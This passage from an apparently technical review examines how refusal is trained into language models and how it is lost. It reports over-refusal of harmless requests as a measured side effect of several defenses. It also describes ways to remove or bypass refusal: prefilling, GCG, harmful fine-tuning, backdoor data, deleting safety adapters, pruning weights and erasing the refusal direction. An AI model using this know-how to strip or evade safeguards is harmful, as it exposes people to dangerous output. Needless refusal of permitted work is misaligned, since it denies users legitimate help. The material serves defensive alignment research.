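|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
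| Mistral-7B, original | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 29.4 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing yields 25 percent. The scores of 9 and 6 percent after full fine-tuning mean that the models were mostly not answering, and Mou and colleagues confirmed by reading the outputs that these models often refused harmless requests. Adding ordinary data repaired much of this damage but weakened the defense against jailbreaks. LoRA avoided most of this trade-off on all three models, so the failure on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct probably does not reflect a general limit for chat models. That model's small size or the choice of benchmarks may explain it.

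LoRA was less effective with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 40 to 29 percent. The good results depend on combining LoRA with training the model simply to imitate refusals.

Mou and colleagues propose treating such adapters as pluggable safety patches. When testers discover new jailbreaks, the developer would train another small adapter on them. To simulate this, they divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group after another. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.3 percent to 10.8, 5.8 and then 1.5 percent, while the model's MMLU score stayed within a point of the original. With full fine-tuning, MMLU fell by about 10 points over the three rounds. This comparison is uneven because full fine-tuning used preference optimization, while the LoRA patches used imitation.

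The LoRA updates were larger than the full fine-tuning updates in most layers, yet they changed the model's internal values less on harmless prompts. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the updates. They compared the main input directions of each update with those of the original weights, and the highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety into a nearly separate subspace, where it does not interfere with other abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found less overlap with LoRA, but the difference was sometimes small. When they removed the remaining overlap, safety dropped until they scaled up the update, and the gains in reasoning were modest and inconsistent.

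### Intruder dimensions

Low overlap with the original weights can also be a warning sign. Shuttleworth and colleagues, who linked LoRA's strong new singular directions to forgetting, call them intruder dimensions. Formally, a singular vector $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are all the original singular vectors and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. In Llama 2 7B, intruders appeared among the ten strongest directions at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 update trained on math had none.

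The original singular vectors together span the whole space, so an intruder must be a mixture of them. A vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each, but it can still affect everything the model does along those directions. Mou and colleagues report low similarities, measured by default against only the eight strongest original directions. These similarities are therefore weak evidence that the safety update leaves other abilities alone, and the paper's benchmark scores are better evidence.

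Shuttleworth and colleagues cut the strongest intruder in each matrix of a Llama 2 7B model trained on math to 30 percent of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the trained task by only 0.1 percent. When they instead weakened original directions of similar strength, the models forgot more.

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning after training on a single task, even when both have learned the task equally well. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) also reported less forgetting with LoRA after training on programming and mathematics, though there LoRA learned less of the new material. A single low-rank update adds only a limited number of intruder dimensions, and the rest of the matrix keeps most of its structure.

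The advantage disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small, older language model, on six tasks in a row. After each task they merged the LoRA update into the weights and started a new one. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at low ranks. Intruders accumulated because each task added its own.

This result is relevant to the plan to add one safety patch after another. Mou and colleagues saw no such decline in three rounds, but all three rounds taught refusal. A real model might receive many more updates for unrelated purposes. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate instead of merging them.

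### Deleting the adapter, and a missing test

Adapters kept separate from the model's weights are easy to remove. The review *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates LoRA changes as fully reversible. A developer can replace a faulty adapter, but anyone else who has the files can also run the model without the safety adapter. Removing it takes no training data or computation.

A developer can prevent this by merging the update into the original weights. Someone with only the merged weights must then train or edit the refusal away. Merging offers little protection if the unpatched model is already public, as the DeepSeek distillations are, because an attacker could download the original.

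Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test their refusals against attacks. They left jailbreaks out of scope because defending against them usually takes other measures, such as input filters. Their safety scores therefore apply only to plain harmful requests. Mou and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, but not further training aimed at removing the patch.

Testing whether low rank makes refusal easier to remove would require training the same refusal into the same model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then attacking both versions equally. No published experiment appears to have done this for ordinary refusal of harmful requests. The closest equivalent uses backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Researchers used both methods to install 15 backdoors, three of them refusals, in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They then trained the models on unrelated material,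 such as answers in the style of a pirate. On average, the LoRA backdoors wore off sooner, and a higher rank narrowed the gap. This suggests that low rank makes a behavior less durable, though some LoRA backdoors survived well, and refusing in response to a trigger differs from recognizing a harmful request.

Studies of unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, have had more mixed results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) removed knowledge about cyberattacks from Llama-3.1-8B by full fine-tuning and by LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64, then retrained the models on part of the removed material. Both methods mainly changed the directions along which the model's internal values vary most, and retraining restored those directions most fully. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that storing the weights at 4 bits each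 disturbed the results of unlearning less after LoRA than after full fine-tuning.

The method used for later training also affects how much of the trained behavior survives. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on clean data erases backdoors more thoroughly than LoRA does, and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that full fine-tuning also weakens refusal more than LoRA. A matched test would therefore have to use the same later training method on both versions, and preferably repeat the comparison with the other method.

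## Refusal training that changes only the first words of an answer

An update of any rank can be shallow in tokens, changing little beyond the first words of an answer. Qi and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training is shallow in this sense, and that this explains why prefilling works and why harmful fine-tuning removes refusal so quickly. They compare the base and chat versions of two open models with 7 billion weights each, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma.

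### A refusal opening in a base model

The chat models begin their refusals with the same few phrases. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such an opening alone by starting the base models' answers with it and letting the models continue. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions without an opening, 14.4 percent after "I apologize", and 2.1 percent after "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figures were 85.4, 14.1 and 1.0 percent.

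In ordinary text, people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfill it, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore get a model through most tests just by making a few opening refusal phrases more likely. To check whether real chat models rely on this shortcut, one has to compare them with their base versions beyond the first words of an answer.

### Divergence token by token

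Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They fed each answer to the base and chat models and, at every position, compared the two models' predictions for the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the chat model assigns to token $v$, $q(v)$ is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probability to every token.

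Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "I" and "Sure". At the first position, the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or about 1.15. If the chat model gives them 0.6 and 0.4 at a later position and the base model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is only 0.02.

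In both model families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5. Safety training therefore affects later tokens too, but much less. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that such evidence comes from selected models and settings and does not establish that this kind of training changes only style.

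### Prefilling and harmful fine-tuning

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.8 to 0.001 and changes nothing else. The answer becomes 800 times less likely, but if a user supplies that first token, the model continues exactly as the base model would.

Prefilling Llama 2 had nearly this effect. The attack success rate was close to zero without prefilling, 42.1 percent when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 percent when they supplied 40. Two other attacks change the opening indirectly. GCG, which adds a string to the prompt that an algorithm has optimized to make an agreeing answer likely, succeeded on 36.5 percent of the requests. Sampling many answers under different settings until one starts without a refusal succeeded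 on 54.9 percent.

Harmful fine-tuning also mainly affected the start of the answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the training error and the gradients (which determine how training changes the weights) were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions moved furthest from the original model's there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

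These measurements fit the idea that training had little to undo, but they show only that the openings changed along with the loss of refusal. To test the idea more directly, Qi and colleagues trained one model to recover from a bad opening and, in other runs, kept the opening from changing.

### Training a return to refusal

For the first remedy, Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model saw up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to continue with the refusal, and in the other half it had to refuse from the start. They also included ordinary requests paired with Llama 2's own answers to keep the model useful.

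The success rate of attacks that prefilled five tokens fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. The model also resisted attacks that its training had not included. GCG's success rate halved to 18.4 percent, and the success rate of repeated sampling fell to 11.3 percent. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent.

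Qi and colleagues did not have Meta's training data, so they applied this training to a finished chat model rather than testing it as part of the original safety training. They compared the result with the original model, which had received no extra safety training. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, added the missing control by training Llama 2 on the same safety data with plain refusals. They also placed harmful text partway through an answer that had begun as a refusal, to test a weakness that recovery training might leave. The table gives attack success rates in percent for harmful text of 25 and 100 tokens.

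| Extra training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training on more plain refusals gave almost no protection, so the benefit comes from training the model to return to refusing. Models that learned to recover from a harmful start could only partly do so when the harmful text came later. For the training in the last row, Lyu and colleagues tried 32 random positions in each refusal and used the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. This nearly closed the gap on Llama 2. On Gemma 2 9B, it worked less well against harmful openings than the simpler recovery training, with 29.2 percent of attacks succeeding at 100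 tokens compared with 22.6 percent.

### Protecting the first five tokens

The second remedy changes the loss, the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes. For a training answer $y$ to a request $x$, Qi and colleagues use

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is the original chat model, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss limits the model's change at position $t$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

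Training multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is $2/(1+10^{\beta_t})$. With $\beta_t = 2$ this is about 0.02, so training almost stops raising that token's probability. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ it is 0.89, and training continues nearly as usual.

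Qi and colleagues combined the loss with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates. The table gives attack success rates in percent after fine-tuning Llama 2 on three harmful and three harmless datasets. The last column gives rates for the model with recovery training, fine-tuned with the ordinary loss and no warm-up. "Obedient persona" data trains the model to present itself as absolutely obedient. In the backdoor data, the harmful examples contain a trigger phrase, and so do the test requests.

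| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Protective loss | Protective loss, warm-up | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 | 55.2 |
| Obedient persona | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 | 53.9 |
| Backdoor | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 80.0 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
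| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The protective loss with warm-up was by far the best defense against harmful data, where warm-up alone did nothing. On the harmless datasets, warm-up alone did nearly as well as the full method, so most of the damage there seems to come from large early updates. Qi and colleagues also found that ten updates on the dialogue summaries raised attack success to 22.1 percent, while more than 600 raised it only to 25.5 percent.

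Which tokens were constrained also mattered. With a weak constraint of 0.1 at every position, harmful examples still raised attack success to 86.2 percent. A strong constraint of 2 at every position held it to 0.5 percent, but the model learned almost nothing, scoring 2.1 percent on school mathematics compared with 41.7 percent after ordinary training. The version that mainly protects the first five tokens scored 37.4 percent on mathematics. A moderate constraint of 0.5 at every position came fairly close, with 7.2 percent attack success and 34.8 percent on mathematics. Protecting the opening is therefore most efficient, though protecting the whole answer evenly also works to some extent.

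The protective loss helps only when the defender controls the fine-tuning, as a company does when customers train its models through an online service. Someone with the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. The last column applies to that case, where recovery training still left attack success between 54 and 80 percent on the harmful datasets.

Even a provider can't stop every fine-tuning attack by protecting only the start of an answer. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) found that fine-tuning attacks with harmless-looking data typically make the first several tokens more compliant. Having an aligned model write the start of each answer consistently blocked these attacks. But a defense that covers only the start does not stop another attack the paper presents, which keeps the opening refusal and changes what follows.

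### Why training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training data. People who write example refusals do not begin with harmful advice and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* that developers also usually penalize large departures from the original model. This penalty favors the smallest change that produces a refusal.

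Bach and colleagues attribute the effect to gradients. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. Late tokens depend on a long context, which dilutes their signal, and each contributes only to its own prediction. The argument assumes that a late position itself weakens learning in any model that writes one token at a time, whatever the text. They support it with reasoning and measurements but do not prove it.

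They look for unfinished training in tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. Such tokens are weak evidence, because each model's probabilities sum to one, so any two models that disagree must have some. However, a training method that penalizes these tokens cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 90.1 to 14.8 percent. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.5 percent with this method and 0.8 percent with recovery training in the same test, so the result does not favor their explanation over one based on the data.

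Lyu and colleagues offer a theorem based on what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken. Formally, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is almost certain of each next token:

$$p_{\mathrm{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t})>1-\epsilon \quad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

A model learns little from tokens it already predicts with high probability. In training on example answers, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.95 when the probability is 0.05 and only 0.01 when it is 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict the rest, so nearly all of the learning comes from the first words.

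The proof first shows that the probabilities at a late position change with the weights at a rate of at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how fast the model's raw scores change. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient, both in training on example refusals and in direct preference optimization, so a small update leaves the late predictions nearly as certain as before. The same reasoning applies to the next update, and after a fixed number of updates, the model's late predictions are still close to those of the base model.

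Besides near-certainty, the theorem assumes that the gradients and second derivatives stay bounded and that the learning rate is set lower when training has more updates, which limits how far training can move the weights. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds on the opening, and prove only that the rest stays unchanged.

The assumption of near-certainty is the hardest to defend. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but leveled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is just $C$, which holds for any model. Lyu and colleagues therefore say their measurements support a softer version of the assumption, in which the model still learns from later tokens, but less than from the opening.

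Both accounts hold that gradients concentrate on early tokens, but Bach and colleagues attribute this to the token's position, while Lyu and colleagues attribute it to how predictable the token already is. Recovery training helps test the two explanations because it places an unexpected refusal up to 100 tokens into an answer. If position were the main obstacle, the model should learn this poorly, yet 256 examples were enough to teach it. The result favors predictability. It also fits the original explanation based on the training data, since ordinary safety data contains no answers that switch to a refusal partway through.

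Shallow alignment is common with current methods, but it can be avoided. Presenting the training data in stages can also deepen the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference optimization with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100.

### Using the early commitment

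If the first words of an answer largely determine the rest, a developer can also choose those words. Gu and colleagues do this with a single token. They collect a model's refusals, record how often each first token occurs, and make the model begin every answer with a token drawn from that record. Llama 2 began all its refusals of 50 harmful requests with "I". A harmless answer can still continue normally after one such token, but a longer refusal phrase would spoil it. In tests on four models against eight kinds of jailbreak, the method substantially reduced harmful output and kept the models usable. However, it doesn't change the weights, so anyone running their own copy of the model can omit it.

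*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit decision. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. In the simpler of two training versions, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its label in the last turn matches the known type of conversation, harmful or harmless, so no judge has to read the reply.

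Across five sets of such attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. The new format without training raised the share to only 66.3 and 71.8 percent. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision line but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test, and against attacks written by people it fell below the original model's level. Removing the assessment lowered safety much less, so the decision line evidently matters more than the assessment before it.

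The training also shifted where the model's predictions change. Compared with those of the same model in the same format before training, the predictions diverged across the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the divergence faded during the reply. The reply so still depends on a short stretch of text near the beginning. When Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. A user who can prefill the answer could presumably exploit this, so the method suits services that do not allow prefilling. Ma and colleagues tested only fixed attack scripts and leave attackers who adapt to the defense as an open problem.

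The stricter decisions also made both models refuse more of the harmless questions in XSTest. The refusal rate on these questions rose from 10.0 to 20.4 percent for Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent for Qwen.

### Token depth and layer depth

Refusal training that changes only the first few tokens of an answer can still change layers throughout the model, because every layer contributes to predicting the first token. Extending the training's effect to later tokens does not make refusal depend on more parts of the network.

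Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tested both kinds of depth in one model. Their method, DeepRefusal, trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing from randomly chosen layers and token positions, so the model must refuse by other means. They also train on harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues did. The table shows attack success rates in percent for versions of Llama 3 8B, first with a prefilled answer and then with the refusal direction erased.

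| Training | Prefilling | Direction erased |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 86.8 | 92.5 |
| Plain refusals | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| Direction removed at random | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Training on harmful openings almost eliminated the weakness to prefilling, but the model still depended on one internal direction. Randomly removing that direction during training reduced this dependence but left prefilling as effective as before. Fixing one weakness can therefore leave the other in place, so a developer has to test for both.

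The combined method worked less well on Llama 2, where erasing the direction still succeeded on 36.9 percent of requests. It also made Llama 3 refuse 28.5 percent of harmless requests, compared with 20.0 percent after training on harmful openings alone. That rate rose to 49.5 percent when Xie and colleagues removed the direction at every opportunity instead of at random. They did not test whether the rebuilt refusal survives further fine-tuning.

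## Finding the weights that carry refusal

Researchers can look for the weights that produce a refusal, which measurements of token depth do not identify, by copying weights from one model into another and testing whether the second model starts to refuse. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with pairs of twin models, which share an architecture but differ in whether they have had safety training.

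### Transplants between twin models

RealSafe-R1-7B is a 28-layer reasoning model made by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 15,000 safety examples. The other pair consists of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and a safety-trained version that a user published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Llama comparison is less controlled because the safety-trained version started from the instruction-tuned Llama, but the paper lists plain Llama-3.1-8B as its counterpart. The copied weights may therefore also reflect instruction tuning.

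For each of three benchmarks, the researchers kept up to 30 harmful requests that the trained model refused and its twin answered. They read every answer themselves. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30, which would be about 30 if a transplant moved all of the refusal and about 0 if it moved none.

| Weights copied | DeepSeek pair, TwinPrompt | DeepSeek pair, SGXSTest | DeepSeek pair, AdvBench | Llama pair, TwinPrompt | Llama pair, SGXSTest | Llama pair, AdvBench |
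|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Lower half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Upper half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In every comparison, transplanting the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting the attention weights. On a larger set of 100 harmful requests, used only for the DeepSeek pair, the model with the MLP transplant refused 61 and the one with the attention transplant refused 8. The MLP transplant also carried over more of RealSafe's mistakes. Out of 100 harmless requests that RealSafe wrongly refuses, the model with the MLP transplant refused 33 and the one with the attention transplant refused 2.

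However, the MLP modules are much larger. In the DeepSeek model, the attention matrices of all 28 layers together hold about 0.8 billion weights, roughly as many as the MLP matrices of any four layers. The researchers also transplanted the MLP weights four layers at a time, which allows a comparison at equal size. These are the refusals out of 30 for the DeepSeek pair, with layers numbered from 0:

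| Layers copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The average block of MLP weights brought 3.6, 2.4 and 6.7 refusals on the three benchmarks, compared with 5, 2 and 10 for the attention weights. Per weight, attention carried about as much refusal as the MLP modules in this model. Most of the refusal moves with the MLP weights, possibly because there are so many of them.

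### Layers 8 to 11

To see how the blocks combine, the researchers ran a greedy search. They started from the untrained twin and, at each step, added whichever remaining MLP block produced the most refusals, until they had copied them all. For both model pairs and on all three benchmarks, the search first added the blocks in layers 8 to 11, somewhat below the middle of the network.

In four of the six searches, the selected block led by only one refusal. In the other two, it tied with other blocks, and the researchers broke the tie by counting safe answers that were not refusals. For the Llama pair on SGXSTest, no single block produced any refusals. On the larger set of 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and the runner-up, layers 20 to 23, produced 11.

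The models generate text partly at random, so repeating a test can change the number of refusals. The researchers tried three orders of adding blocks on 30 harmless requests. All three orders end in the same model, with every MLP block copied, so that model was tested three times. For the DeepSeek pair, it refused 3, 3 and 6 of the requests, so a lead of one refusal is well within this variation.

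Layers 8 to 11 probably contribute, since they came first or tied for first in every test, including the larger one. But they do not account for most of the refusal behavior. In the DeepSeek pair, the upper half of the network, which excludes these layers, produced at least as many refusals as the lower half on each benchmark. On the larger set, the upper half produced 44 refusals and the lower half 24.

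Adding blocks sometimes reduced refusal. On TwinPrompt, the DeepSeek hybrid went from 7 refusals with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. Five of the six searches had at least one such drop, and the larger test also had one, from 64 to 61. Some of these drops may come from the search method. Each step keeps the best of several noisy counts, which is often inflated by chance, but the last step has only one block left to add and so produces only one count.

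The Llama pair provides stronger evidence that the blocks interact. On TwinPrompt, copying its eight blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total, while copying them together produced 21. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. Refusal in this model seems to need changes in many layers at once rather than in a single place.

A transplant tests only whether the copied weights are enough to make the twin refuse. The researchers did not test whether refusal in the safety-trained model depends on particular layers, which would require replacing those layers with untrained weights.

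### Removing weights

Earlier searches mostly worked by removal. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that Llama 2-Chat needs in order to refuse, using the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. One of their methods scores each weight $w$ by

$$I(w) = \left|\,w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

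averaged over a set of harmful requests with refusals. The loss $L$ is low when the model predicts the refusal well, so the score estimates how much the model's refusals would suffer if $w$ became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, and so does a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 1.

Removing the weights with the highest refusal scores from the 7B model eliminated refusal, but it also lowered average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Wei and colleagues therefore scored every weight again on ordinary requests and removed only those that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary answers. Removing these weights, less than 3 percent of the total, raised attack success to nearly 100 percent and kept accuracy above 0.5.

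The researchers also removed directions from the output of each matrix instead of single weights. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions, about 2.5 percent, was enough to disable most refusals. These small percentages cover only the part of refusal that can be removed without much damage to the model's other abilities. The full set of weights involved in refusing is larger and overlaps with the weights the model uses for everything else.

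Wei and colleagues found that refusal overlapped less with other abilities in MLP layers than in attention layers. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari used transplants to measure a different quantity, how much refusal each module carries, though they see the two results as agreeing. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) found that, within the MLP, refusal in Llama 2-Chat 7B depended most on the down projection, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman had more success adding refusal through the up projection.

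Wei and colleagues also tested whether the parts of a model that contain information about harm are the parts that cause refusal. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 7B model's 1,024 heads, the separate units that compute attention. For more than half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 percent accuracy. Yet removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the selected weights did, when both removals reduced general accuracy equally. Information about harm is therefore present in many heads, and finding it in one does not show that the model's refusals depend on that head.

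### Directions and layers

Arditi and colleagues searched the activations instead of the weights. They computed their difference of averages at every layer and at several positions between the request and the answer. They then tested the resulting directions on separate requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing other behavior the least.

Adding this direction at a single layer was enough to cause refusals. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, writing that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by erasing the direction at every layer and token position. This shows that refusal depends on the direction, but not which weights write it into the residual stream.

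The effect also varied between model families. After the corresponding weight edit, attack success was between 75 and 84 percent on three Qwen models, with or without a system prompt. On Llama 2-Chat 70B, it was 62.9 percent without the system prompt and 4.4 percent with it. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the system prompt did not fully explain the difference. Some of Llama's refusals apparently do not depend on the erased direction.

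Later work found many directions that affect refusal. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of them, which form cones with several dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but pushing a model's activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all 11 kinds share, with further features that shape the style of each.

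Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for a continuous range of layers that carries refusal. They compared the activations for pairs of requests by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the early layers, a harmful and a harmless request were about as similar as two harmless ones. In the middle layers, the mixed pairs became less similar than the harmless pairs, and this gap leveled off in later layers. According to Baek's slides on *Safety Layers*, a comparison with pretrained versions of the models suggests that the gap results from safety training.

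To find where the layers involved in safety begin and end, Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counted the model's refusals of 731 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. They then extended the range one layer at a time. They expected strengthening a layer involved in safety to cause more refusals, and strengthening an unrelated layer to dilute the effect.

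This gave layers 6 to 12 for Llama 3 8B, 6 to 14 for Llama 2 7B, 6 to 11 for Gemma 2B, and 11 to 15 for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Both Llama ranges include layers 8 to 11, the block that ranked first in the transplant searches.

### How different answers can all be right

Suppose the early layers of a network compute a representation of what a request means. When the request is harmful, the MLP modules in layers 8 to 11 add a vector along the refusal direction, and later layers turn that vector into the words "I cannot".

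Four methods of locating refusal would give different results, all of them correct. Transplanting weights from the fine-tuned model into a copy that wasn't fine-tuned would single out layers 8 to 11, provided that the copy could already carry out the other steps of refusing. Removing weights one by one would identify important weights at every step, since damage to any step can break the refusal. Excluding the weights needed for ordinary answers would then drop many of those in the early layers. Comparing activations would pick out the layers where the new vector appears. Erasing that vector's direction would stop the refusals without identifying a layer.

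Other disagreements are harder to explain. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons, defined as whole rows or columns of a weight matrix, that affected the model's processing of every harmful request in a set. These neurons held less than 1 percent of the weights. Most were in attention modules, and the first several layers mattered most. The transplants, by contrast, pointed to MLP modules and somewhat higher layers.

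The selection rule may explain some of this. A neuron that helps the model read any request will also matter for every harmful request, so the rule can select neurons that have no special connection to refusal.

### Searching again with other requests

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection. If a model has a definite safety region, searches using different harmful requests should find the same region. Earlier studies had tested whether changing a region affects refusal and spares other abilities, but they had not checked whether different requests lead to the same region.

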